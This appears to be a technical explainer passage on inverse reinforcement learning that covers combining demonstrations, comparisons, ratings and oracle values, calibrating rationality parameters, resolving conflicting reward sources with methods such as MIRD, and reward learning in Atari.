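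A softmax demonstrator and a judge who never makes mistakes are one pair that passes this test. In the spilled coffee example, the demonstrator's choices show only that the rewards for a spill and for a clean crossing add up to −8. The judge prefers a clean crossing to the hallway, so a clean crossing has a reward above −0.9. A spill must therefore have a reward below −7.1, which neither source could have shown alone.

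Comparisons add no information to a complete, exact return oracle, because the exact returns already determine the answer to every comparison. Comparisons are worth collecting alongside direct evaluations only because real evaluations are expensive, noisy or incomplete. A person who rates two routes both 7 out of 10 may still be able to say which is better. A checker that passes any delivered cup gives the rug and hallway routes the same score, but a single comparison can distinguish them.

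### An example with three outcomes

Suppose an agent chooses once among outcomes A, B and C, whose true rewards are 3, 1 and 0. It may also be offered a gamble with an even chance of A or C. The gamble has an average reward of 1.5, so the agent should prefer it to B.

An optimal demonstrator picks A, which shows that A is at least as good as B and C. If an errorless judge adds that B is better than C, the learner has the full order. Rewards of (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) both fit this order, but B is better than the gamble only under (3, 2, 0). Further errorless comparisons between the three outcomes can't help, since this order already determines their answers.

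Now suppose the judge makes Bradley-Terry errors, choosing A over B 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The log odds are 2 and 1. If the learner knows that β is 1, these are the gaps in reward, so the rewards are (c + 3, c + 1, c) for some unknown c. One oracle value for any of the three outcomes then determines all three rewards.

If β is unknown, the frequencies show only that the first gap is twice the second, so the rewards are (c + 3k, c + k, c), where k = 1/β. The learner now needs oracle values for two different outcomes. For example, values of 3 for A and 0 for C give k = 1, so β = 1.

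The agent can choose between B and the gamble without an oracle. The gamble is worth c + 1.5k and B is worth c + k, so the gamble is better whatever c and β are. The agent needs the oracle values when it has to compare the outcomes with something whose reward is known. For example, if the gamble carries a known penalty of 0.4, it is better than B only if k is above 0.8.

Without the choice frequencies, the two oracle values would have left B anywhere between 0 and 3. A third oracle value, for B, would have made the comparisons redundant. Comparisons replace more oracle values as the number of outcomes grows. If Bradley-Terry comparisons link a hundred outcomes, two oracle values can take the place of a hundred. However, the learner needs many answers to estimate the gaps precisely. Even with 100 answers to each question, the estimated gaps of 2 and 1 would have standard errors of about 0.3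 and 0.2.

### How to act when many rewards still fit

The feasible set often still contains rewards that call for different actions. Most existing methods, according to Lazzati and Metelli, then act on an arbitrary reward from the set as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss instead:

x* = argmin_x max_{r ∈ F} L(r, x)

Here F is the feasible set and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. The worst-case loss of x* is called the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. It is zero if one option is best under every reward in F. If it is too large, the learner has to gather more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

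This turns Skalse and colleagues' all-or-nothing test for harmless ambiguity into a matter of degree. Suppose two candidate reward functions remain, and they assign three actions the rewards (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0). The best action differs between them, so the evidence fails the test. Yet always taking the first action loses at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that an equal mixture of the first two actions would be better still, but this seems to be a mistake, because the mixture loses 0.5 if the first candidate is true. The minimax choice is to take the first action with probability 10/11 and the second otherwise, which limits the expected loss to about 0.09.

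Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles only the task of estimating how much better one policy is than another. It accepts demonstrations with a stated maximum shortfall, errorless comparisons of trajectories, and errorless comparisons of policies, such as a judgement on which of two people drives better after watching many of their trips. It finds the largest and smallest difference in return that the feasible set allows, and reports the midpoint. Before the oracle's answer in the coffee example, x was between −4.9 and −2.4, so the hallway was better than the rug route by between 1.5 and 4.0. The midpoint is 2.8, with an error of at most about 1.2, and the true difference is 3.1.

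Lazzati and Metelli proved that the data and computation Rob-ReL needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. They assumed that some reward satisfies every constraint by some margin. This excludes demonstrators the learner assumes are perfectly optimal, because no one can exceed the optimum by any margin.

Rob-ReL was tested on a simulated three-lane road, where a driver passes balls, squares and triangles worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task was to estimate how much better it is to keep steering right than to keep steering left, and the true difference was 0.39. Six pieces of evidence came from three sources: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Together they were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so they did not establish which policy was better. Rob-ReL's estimate was 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82, whereas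 an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The experiment was a small illustration, and the algorithm was given the exact policies and transition probabilities.

The minimax rule does not account for how plausible each candidate reward is, so a single implausible one can determine the choice. A learner with a prior over rewards could minimise the average loss instead.

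Feasible sets are also hard to estimate in large problems. Lazzati and colleagues proved that a learner can't estimate the whole set efficiently when there are very many states, even if rewards and transitions are linear in a few known features. They suggest measuring how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal under a candidate reward, instead of only checking whether the candidate is in the set. With linear features, the amount of data needed to learn the transitions then depends on the number of features, not the number of states. A reward under which an expert is almost optimal also no longer counts as refuted.

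### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

The guest who crossed the rug was informative because the learner had a limit on how bad the choice could be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to groups of demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. Each demonstrator k has a declared bound ε_k on how far their return falls short of the best possible return. The feasible set contains every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds.

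Checking a bound seems to require solving the whole decision problem for each candidate reward, to find out what the best return is. Linear programming avoids this. Let d_k(s, a) be the discounted share of time that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. A reward r is feasible if some function v of the state satisfies

(1 − γ) E[v(S₀)] − Σ r(s, a) d_k(s, a) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k

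v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(S′)] for every state s and action a

Here S₀ is the starting state. The second line forces v to be at least as high as the optimal value in every state, and the optimal value itself satisfies it. The first line then limits each demonstrator's shortfall, with returns multiplied by 1 − γ. In a grid of 100 squares with four actions, the program has 400 unknown rewards and 100 unknown values. If the learner also knows that demonstrator i outperforms demonstrator j by at least g, it can add a further linear constraint:

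Σ r(s, a) (d_i(s, a) − d_j(s, a)) ≥ g

Adding a demonstrator shrinks the feasible set exactly when some reward still in the set implies that the demonstrator falls short of optimal by more than the declared bound. Kim and colleagues also proved two results about how closely the set approaches the rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal. The first applies when a mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second does not require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, as long as their combined strengths cover the task. They constructed cases in which maximum entropy IRL and a ranking-based method keep a fixed error, while the feasible-set method's error can be made arbitrarily small.

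The main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts. In one version, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows how far the true optimal policy scored below the best policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
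|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is more striking because the feasible-set method learned from 20 demonstrators who were all poor. Maximum entropy IRL fits a single reward to the pooled behaviour, and at any given portal 19 of the 20 demonstrators took the long way round.

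These scores need careful interpretation because a constant reward would have scored a perfect 0, since it makes every policy optimal. Constant rewards remain in the feasible set unless the learner has a constraint such as the known gap g. Kim and colleagues avoided them by choosing the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a deliberately weak baseline policy.

A second experiment used a measure on which a constant reward does badly. Five simulated demonstrators solved arithmetic problems by calling software tools, and each knew how to use only one of the five tools. The researchers trained a small language model on this data to score answers, then tested how often it scored a correct answer above one that was nearly correct. The feasible-set method succeeded 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, below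 the 50% that a constant score would get. For each tool, four of the five demonstrators used it wrongly, so a method that rewards common behaviour learns to score the mistakes higher when trained on all five.

The declared bounds are the weak point, because a bound that is too small can exclude the true reward and one that is too large excludes almost nothing. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while checking performance on validation data.

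### Evidence from several environments

Skalse and colleagues point out that most sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity within one environment, which limits how much combining them can add. The same kind of evidence from a second environment may be more useful.

The cup with a lid is an example. Without the lid, the choices of a softmax carrier with β = 1 gave the learner an average reward of −4 for stepping on the rug. With the lid, she takes the hallway only 47.5% of the time, from which the learner can work out an average of −0.8. If s is the reward for a spill and c the reward for a clean crossing, then

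0.5s + 0.5c = −4 and 0.1s + 0.9c = −0.8

The only solution is s = −8 and c = 0. If an action has more than two possible outcomes, the learner needs one suitably different environment for each outcome.

Fewer environments are enough if the reward depends only on the state and action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that two usually suffice for demonstrators who follow a maximum causal entropy policy. In one environment, the rewards that fit such a policy π are

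R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

where v can be any function of the state. A second environment gives another formula for the same reward, with its own policy, transition probabilities and function v. Setting the two equal gives one equation for every state and action. In the grid of 100 squares, that makes 400 equations for 200 unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. Two demonstrators who share a reward but discount the future differently can serve the same purpose.

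In practice, "differ enough" is a demanding condition. Cao and colleagues warn that estimation errors can make the solution unstable when the equations are nearly redundant. If the lid cut spills only from 50% to 49%, an error of 0.1 in the second average would change the estimated difference between s and c by 10. With the real lid, the same error changes it by 0.25.

Demonstrators who never make mistakes can also reveal the reward if the learner sets the tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) treats a person's reward as the sum of a private part that is the same in every task, such as courtesy to other drivers, and a known part that belongs to the task, such as a reward for parking. The learner designs a task where the person, in each state, can either stay or move to a reference state whose reward is 0. If the known reward for staying is −0.5 and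 she stays, her private reward for that state is at least 0.5. The next task tests the middle of the remaining range.

One demonstration does this for every state at once. If private rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. Like the oracle values in the three-outcome example, the known task rewards supply a scale, so choices that would otherwise reveal only the order of the rewards also reveal how far apart they are.

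A learner rarely has such freedom to design tasks, so Amin and colleagues also studied tasks that arrive in any order, where the person gives a demonstration only after the agent makes a significant mistake. The agent keeps a region of candidate rewards, acts on the one at its centre, and cuts the region through the centre after each mistake. The number of mistakes is at most on the order of d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of reward parameters and ε is the loss that the person tolerates. For ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound in the proof is about 1,060 mistakes, so it guarantees that learning ends, but not that it ends quickly. The agent may never identify the reward, since it can copy the first demonstration if the same task keeps returning.

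Larian and colleagues combined several environments with several kinds of feedback. They proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave some ambiguity about the reward if the available trajectories don't vary in every respect that the reward depends on. For instance, if every route through a house crosses the same length of rug, neither demonstrations nor comparisons of complete routes can reveal how much the owner minds the rug being walked on.

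The next experiment tested a teaching program that knows the true reward and picks informative environments first, then informative feedback within them. On simulated grids that the learner had not seen, the resulting policies performed as well as optimal ones, or nearly so, and much better than policies learned from the same amount of randomly chosen feedback. This was true both when demonstrations were combined with another kind of feedback and when each kind was used alone, so the experiment is better evidence for choosing environments well than for mixing kinds of feedback.

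When feedback was chosen at random, how much the learner gained depended heavily on what the feedback covered. On grids with lava, the learner got more information from emergency stops, where a person halts the agent partway, than from comparisons. Stops tended to come just before the agent entered the lava, while two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it.

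## How are the sources merged in one statistical model, and what if they conflict?

A statistical model keeps every candidate reward function and adjusts the probability of each based on how well it predicts the evidence. A learner that instead discarded every candidate in conflict with the evidence could lose the true reward function after a single mistake by the person. To use several sources, the learner needs a likelihood for each, which gives the probability of the feedback if a given reward function were the true one.

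### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derived likelihoods for many kinds of feedback from one template. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C. Reward functions assign numbers to trajectories, not to sentences or button presses, so a grounding function ψ translates each option into a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. Better options are exponentially more likely:

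P(c | r, C) = exp(β E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ_c′ exp(β E[r(ψ(c′))])

Here r(ψ(c)) is the return of the trajectory that c stands for, E averages over trajectories if c stands for several, and the sum runs over all options c′ in C.

For a comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown, each scored by its own return, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have produced, which gives the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, with β added. But if the outcomes of actions are uncertain, nobody can choose a whole trajectory in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats a demonstration as a series of choices, one per state. The options are the available actions, and soft action values replace returns.

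The template also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice:

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | Itself |
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | The path so far and then standing still, or the robot's planned path |
| An instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | An even mix of the trajectories that obey it |
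| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | The robot's trajectory, or the one the person expected |
| A reward function written by a designer | Every reward function the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environments |

Suppose the coffee owner could have said either "avoid the rug" or "take any route". The first stands for an even mix of the hallway and garden routes, which has an average return of 7.3. The second stands for an even mix of those two and the rug route. If stepping on the rug has a reward of −4, the average over all three routes is 6.6, and with β = 1 she says "avoid the rug" 68% of the time. If the reward is 0, the average is 7.9 and she says it 36% of the time. Hearing "avoid the rug" therefore favours −4 over 0 by almost two to one.

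Jeon and colleagues also justify the exponential form. Suppose a person settles for options that are on average ε worse than the best one. Many distributions have that average, and the one with maximum entropy is the softmax. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β. If the options are worth 3, 1 and 0, then β = 1 gives an average shortfall of 0.35, and β = 0 gives 1.67, the same as picking at random.

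Researchers still use this template, as Larian and colleagues do in their 2026 work on teaching. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) extends it to partial orderings of the fragments a learner has observed.

### Adding direct evaluations

Ratings fit the template badly. Metz and colleagues describe a rating as a choice among the possible scores for one trajectory, with every score standing for that same trajectory. The formula then makes all scores equally likely, so a rating would carry no information about the reward. A reward oracle therefore needs a separate likelihood.

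The simplest assumption is that the oracle reports the true return G plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ:

p(y | r) ∝ exp(−(y − G)² / (2σ²))

The negative logarithm of this likelihood is the squared error (y − G)² divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Fitting a reward model to scores by least squares therefore amounts to assuming Gaussian noise. As σ shrinks to zero, the formula becomes the exact constraint G = y.

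Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, object that people don't use rating scales evenly, so a step from 6 to 7 may mean more than a step from 7 to 8. They assume that the person perceives the return with some noise and reports the interval it falls into:

P(rating k | r) = F(ψ_k − G) − F(ψ_{k−1} − G)

F is the logistic curve, and the ψ's are now the cutpoints between ratings, which needn't be evenly spaced. Suppose a rating of 7 covers perceived returns from 7 to 9. The hallway route, with a return of 8.1, gets a 7 with probability 0.46, and the rug route, with a return of 5, gets a 7 with probability 0.10.

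To combine the sources, the learner multiplies the likelihoods:

P(r | feedback) ∝ P(r) × Π_i P(c_i | r, C_i, β_i) × Π_j p(y_j | r, σ_j)

P(r) is the prior, i runs over the choices, and j runs over the oracle values. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of losses, one for each piece of feedback. Earlier methods often added such losses with hand-picked weights, or trained a separate reward model on each source and reconciled their scales afterwards. Baur and colleagues criticise both practices. Their algorithm trains one neural network to output a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action, and it adds the losses from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops without weighting them. In their benchmarks, rewards inferred jointly did better than rewards inferred from a single type of feedback.

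β and σ still act as weights on the sources. Halving σ, for example, makes each squared error count four times as much. The advantage of β and σ over hand-picked weights is that they describe how reliable a source is, which one can measure.

### A worked update

Take the agent that chooses among outcomes A, B and C. Suppose the learner considers three candidate rewards, all equally probable at first, and assumes β = 1. The demonstrator picks A, and a judge then prefers B to C. Under the candidate (3, 1, 0), the demonstrator picks A with probability

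e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 20.1 / 23.8 = 0.84

and the judge prefers B to C with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73. The product is 0.62. The learner does the same for the other candidates and divides each product by the total. Finally, an oracle with σ = 0.5 values B at 1.2. Under (3, 1, 0), this multiplies the likelihood by exp(−0.2² / 0.5) = 0.92.

| Candidate (A, B, C) | Picks A | Prefers B to C | Product | Posterior | Oracle factor | New posterior |
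|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| (3, 2, 0) | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| (1, 3, 0) | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |

The demonstration makes (1, 3, 0) improbable but barely distinguishes between the other two. The demonstration slightly favours a low value for B and the comparison slightly favours a high one, and these effects almost cancel.

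The oracle value changes what the agent should do. Suppose the agent can choose between B and a gamble with an even chance of A or C. Before the oracle's answer, B is worth 1.62 on average over the posterior and the gamble 1.42, so the agent takes B. Afterwards, B is worth 1.23 and the gamble 1.50, so the agent takes the gamble. This is also the right choice if the true reward is (3, 1, 0).

Jeon and colleagues tried a different mixture on a simulated robot arm, whose reward trades off smooth movement, distance from a table and distance from a person. A designer first wrote a reward function that worked in two training environments. Many other rewards explained the resulting behaviour equally well but led to different movements in two test environments. The designer then improved one of the robot's trajectories and answered one comparison. Every reward consistent with all this feedback gave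 the right movement in all four environments. The feedback was hand-picked for illustration, and the model assumed error-free choices, so each choice ruled out every reward that conflicted with it.

### What the product takes for granted

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward. Suppose the judge in the worked example prefers B to C ten times out of ten. If she reconsiders each time, this is good evidence that B's reward is much higher than C's, because under (3, 1, 0) she should choose C about a quarter of the time. Without the oracle value, the posterior for (3, 2, 0) rises to 0.65 and that for (3, 1, 0) falls to 0.12. But if she remembers her first answer and repeats it, the other nine add no information, and counting them wrongly lowers the probability of the true reward.

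Interpreting a choice also requires knowing what the options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that implicit options are risky because nobody observes them. Suppose the robot is about to step onto the rug and the owner switches it off in the kitchen. In their model, she chose between no coffee, with a return of 0, and the rug route, with a return of x + 9, where x is the reward for stepping on the rug. The likeliest explanation is then that x is below −9. More probably, she expected to send the robot through the hallway instead, but the model doesn't include that option. In Baur and colleagues' model, a stop becomes more likely as the robot's actions fall further short of the best available ones, so x only has to be below −0.9. With x = −4 and their severity parameter at 1, she stops the robot with probability 0.95, compared with 0.007 in the first model.

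The product also leaves out the evidence in a person's choice of feedback type. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected its movement instead, and presumably had a reason not to. Jeon and colleagues propose modeling this choice as another reward-rational choice, with its own β.

### Why each source needs its own β

With one source and unlimited data, assuming the wrong β does little harm. If a demonstrator's β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. With several sources, the learner has to fit one reward function to all of them, so it can't double the rewards to make up for a wrong β in just one source.

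Suppose A is worth 2 more than B. A demonstrator with β = 1 choosing between them picks A 88% of the time, and a judge with β = 2 prefers A 98% of the time. If the learner assumes β = 1 for both, the demonstrator's choices imply a gap of 2 and the judge's answers a gap of 4. With 1,000 choices from each, maximizing the product of the two likelihoods gives a gap of 2.6 with a standard error of 0.09, which is almost seven standard errors above the true gap of 2.

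Giving each source its own β removes the contradiction. The learner can then estimate from the same data that the judge's β is twice the demonstrator's. But it needs oracle values for two outcomes to find either β individually, as in the earlier three-outcome example.

Most earlier work set β to 1 or another fixed value for every type of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether this matters, using grids of 100 squares in four colours where the reward depends on the colour. They first estimated β in a calibration phase, in which the person is told a reward function and gives feedback as if it were their own. The program then picks the β that best explains the feedback. With four known rewards and five answers for each, the average error in β was about 0.05. After calibration, the program inferred an unknown reward from five more answers.

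When simulated people were very noisy, learners with a calibrated β lost far less reward than learners that assumed β = 1, and they did about as well as learners that knew the true β. The candidate rewards were all vectors of length one, so rescaling the reward couldn't compensate for an error in β.

Assuming too high a β did much more damage than assuming too low a one. Suppose that, of the three candidate rewards, the truth is (3, 1, 0), and that the demonstrator's β is 1, so she picks B about 11% of the time. If the learner assumes β = 5, a choice of B is almost impossible under (3, 1, 0) but merely unlikely under (3, 2, 0). It would take about 750 choices of A to outweigh one choice of B, so the learner converges on (3, 2, 0) and chooses B over the gamble. A learner that assumes β = 0.2 still converges on (3, 1, 0), although it needs about 1.5 times as much data as it would with the right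 β.

Ghosal and colleagues proved a general version of the first half, that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. For the other half, they argue that if a person is optimal, the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes, but this isn't true in general. Choosing A is optimal under both (3, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0), but the choice is more likely under the first at every positive β, even when the second is true. Still, an optimal choice from n options always has a probability of at least 1/n under the true reward, so it can't count against that reward as heavily as a mistake can. Their advice to err on the low side when β is uncertain seems sound.

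They also ran a study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. They made demonstrating hard by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key. Comparing was easy because people had unlimited time and saw a count of the steps on each colour. When testing each reward function, they estimated β from the data for the other four.

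| Feedback | Did a calibrated β beat β = 1? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| Program chooses between the two | Yes, by a particularly large margin | 0.0001 |

The participants were close to optimal at comparisons, so the exact β hardly mattered for those. When the program could choose the type of question, β also affected its choice. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the smallest p-value may overstate the evidence.

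Calibration is awkward in practice, because it requires people to act on a reward function that isn't theirs. The Bayesian method of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis avoids this by inferring β along with the reward. Such a model could include a separate β for each source, but the overall scale would then have to come from the prior or an oracle.

### Errors in the model of the person

Real people's choices don't follow a softmax for any β. Skalse and Abate worked out how far a demonstrator can depart from the learner's model before the inferred reward becomes inaccurate, assuming unlimited data. Their stricter standard of accuracy requires the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, while the looser one requires only that it have the right optimal policies.

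| Learner's model | Actual behaviour that still gives the right ranking | Actual behaviour that still gives the right optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | A softmax with a different β | Any behaviour in which every action has some probability and the optimal actions have the highest |
| Maximum causal entropy | The same model with a different degree of randomness | No simple description |
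| Optimal | None | None |

The softmax model is robust by the looser standard however a demonstrator distributes her mistakes, as long as the best action in each state is her most frequent one. By the stricter standard, it is robust only to a wrong β.

Neither standard is met if the discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong. Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in either can make the inferred reward differ from the true one by 0.5, or arbitrarily close to 0.5, on their 0-to-1 scale.

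Potential shaping explains the result for the discount factor. If the learner assumes a discount factor of γ₁, it can't distinguish a reward R from R + γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Now suppose the true discount factor is γ₂. We can rewrite the second reward as

R + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) + [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)]

The part in square brackets is harmless shaping at γ₂, but the middle term is a real bonus for entering s′. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91, the true one is 0.90 and Φ is 1,000 at some state, the bonus is 10, as much as the coffee robot earns for reaching the desk. A prior that favours small rewards would make such a large potential unlikely. An oracle value for a single move into or out of that state would also reveal the error, because the move's reward would be wrong by hundreds.

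Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging in the worst case. A softmax demonstrator with β = 1 picks the first of two options 50.025% of the time if their rewards are 0.001 and 0, and 49.975% of the time if they are −0.001 and 0. The rewards are opposites, but the behaviour is almost the same. Skalse and Abate proved that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this weakness. They add that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which are unlikely to be anyone's true reward.

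Their theorems describe the worst case, and Ghosal and colleagues' simulations give some idea of the typical case. They simulated people who discount the future too steeply, an example of a wrong discount factor, and people who attend mainly to the most intense moments of an experience. A calibrated β reduced the loss from both biases. With moderate versions of the two together, learners that assumed β = 1 lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour, compared with 11% for learners with a calibrated β and 5% for learners that knew the exact biases. Calibration didn't help with people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, because no softmax policy resembled their behaviour when the bias was strong.

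A second source can help if it doesn't share the first one's errors. Someone who misjudges how slippery a floor is will give poor demonstrations, but the misjudgement doesn't affect her comparison of two finished trips across it. Skalse and Abate's theorems on misspecification cover only demonstrations, so they don't rule out correcting errors with a second source. They also don't show how a learner could tell which source is faulty.

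### When sources contradict each other

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A program that learns from her words will be confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her behaviour will be confident that she prefers cake, so at least one of them will be wrong. She may have said toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but keep giving in.

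Multiplying the likelihoods works badly when the sources conflict. Every candidate reward conflicts with one source or the other, so all the products are tiny. Dividing by their total then gives the least bad candidate a probability close to 1.

For example, suppose we add a second oracle to the worked update. The first valued B at 1.2, and the second, also with σ = 0.5, values it at 3.0. The posterior becomes 0.01 for (3, 1, 0), 0.98 for (3, 2, 0) and 0.01 for (1, 3, 0). Almost all the probability is now on B being worth 2, which neither oracle reported. If both oracles were as accurate as assumed, their values would differ this much only about 1% of the time, so it's more plausible that one of them is faulty. In that case B is probably worth about 1 or about 3.

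A modest fix is to include the possibility of failure in the likelihood, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that 10% of answers are random. If each oracle has a 10% chance of returning an arbitrary number between 0 and 4, the three probabilities become 0.36, 0.57 and 0.07, which reflect the evidence much better. But this requires guessing how often sources fail and what they report when they do.

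Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoid modelling the failure. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts from two reward functions that the learner has already inferred from different sources, and it returns a distribution over rewards. To draw one reward from this distribution, the program:

1. draws a random proportion b between 0 and 1;
2. simulates a set of trajectories, each of which pursues the first reward with probability b and the second otherwise;
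3. runs maximum causal entropy IRL on the whole set, as if one person had produced it.

In Alice's case, some draws give a reward that leads to cake, some to toast, and others to a mixture of the two, so the spread comes from the disagreement. By contrast, multiplying two Gaussian likelihoods gives a posterior whose width depends only on the two σ's, so it is the same whether or not the sources agree.

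The behaviour under any reward in the MIRD distribution is provably a mixture of the behaviours under the two input rewards. So optimising any reward in the distribution does at least as well, under the true reward, as optimising the worse of the two inputs. If both inputs lead to the same amount of something, such as soap used per wash, then so does every reward in the distribution.

That last property is a weakness if both inputs are partly wrong, so the team proposed a variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features"). It assumes that each source may have some weights wrong, and it mixes the behaviours from every reward that can be built by taking each weight from one input or the other. If the inputs disagree on ten weights, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rewards.

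The experiments used a small simulated kitchen, where the agent can irreversibly turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. The agent plans with the whole distribution over rewards and avoids actions that would prevent it from satisfying a reward that might be the true one. The researchers compared seven ways of combining two rewards, with five random seeds each. The table shows four of these methods.

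| Input rewards | Adding the inputs | Gaussian product | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake 3, pasta 1; toast 3, pasta 1 | Makes cake or toast | Keeps the flour | Makes dough | Keeps the flour |
| Both favour cake | Makes cake | Doesn't make cake | Makes cake | Makes cake |
| One favours toast, the other cake less strongly | Makes toast | Less reliable than MIRD | Usually makes dough and waits | Usually makes dough and waits |

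In the first test, the right behaviour depends on which inputs might be wrong. If one of the inputs is correct, Alice wants cake or toast, so making dough is useful. If both 3s are errors, she wants pasta, and the agent should have kept the flour. MIRD suits the first case and MIRD-IF suits the second. No method can suit both, because the two cases have identical inputs but require incompatible actions.

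The second test shows that a distribution can also be too wide. One source gave cake a reward of 1 and the other gave it about 0.1. The Gaussian product had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, although both sources indicated that she likes it. The agent held back to avoid doing something irreversible.

In the third test, the researchers varied the reward for cake from 0.01 to 0.7 while toast stayed at 1. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to follow the larger reward, because they mix behaviours rather than reward values. Their agent occasionally did nothing. If every simulated trajectory in a draw made toast, the IRL step could assign a negative reward to dough, and the agent then avoided making it.

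Caution is most useful when the agent can ask a question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant that has to book a flight for Alice. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually booked the cheapest. Suppose her statement implies weights of −1 on cost and −9 on time, and her past bookings imply the reverse. If the assistant averages the two rewards, it books the $2 flight without asking. A distribution covering all the trade-offs in between would leave all four flights as possible choices, and one question could settle which to book. The researchers didn't test this use. When the inputs disagree about more than one feature, MIRD doesn't guarantee that the distribution covers all these trade-offs, although MIRD-IF does.

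MIRD also needs known transition probabilities and a complete run of IRL for every reward it draws, which would take a great deal of computation outside a toy environment. Because it responds only to disagreement between the sources, it offers no protection when both are wrong in the same way.

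## What happens when demonstrations and comparisons are trained together?

Multiplying the likelihoods of demonstrations and comparisons is easy with three candidate rewards, but hard when the reward model is a neural network. The likelihood of a demonstration contains a sum over every trajectory the person could have produced, which is impossible to compute for a video game or a conversation. Practical methods differ mainly in how they avoid computing this sum. Some use demonstrations to teach the agent how to act and learn the reward from comparisons alone. Others turn the demonstrations into comparisons, or contrast them with the agent's own behaviour.

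### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, wanted to fix two weaknesses in the method of Christiano and colleagues. An agent that starts by acting at random produces few clips worth comparing, and comparisons convey only a few hundred bits per hour of human work. They added three to nine episodes of expert play for each of nine Atari games, and trained the agent in three steps:

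1. The agent learns to imitate the expert. A loss term pushes the value of each demonstrated action above the values of the other actions by a fixed margin.
2. The agent plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from its play, each about 1.7 seconds long.
3. The program fits a reward network to the answers, then repeats Christiano and colleagues' cycle of agent training, new comparisons and reward updates for 500 rounds.

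The imitation loss applies throughout training, but it affects only the agent's policy. The reward network learns from comparisons alone. In a variant, the reward network also learns from the demonstrations through automatically labelled comparisons. The program pairs each clip from the agent's first round of play with a random demonstration clip and labels the demonstration clip as better.

The table gives scores for eight of the games, with 6,800 comparisons from a simulated teacher. The last column includes the automatic labels.

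| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
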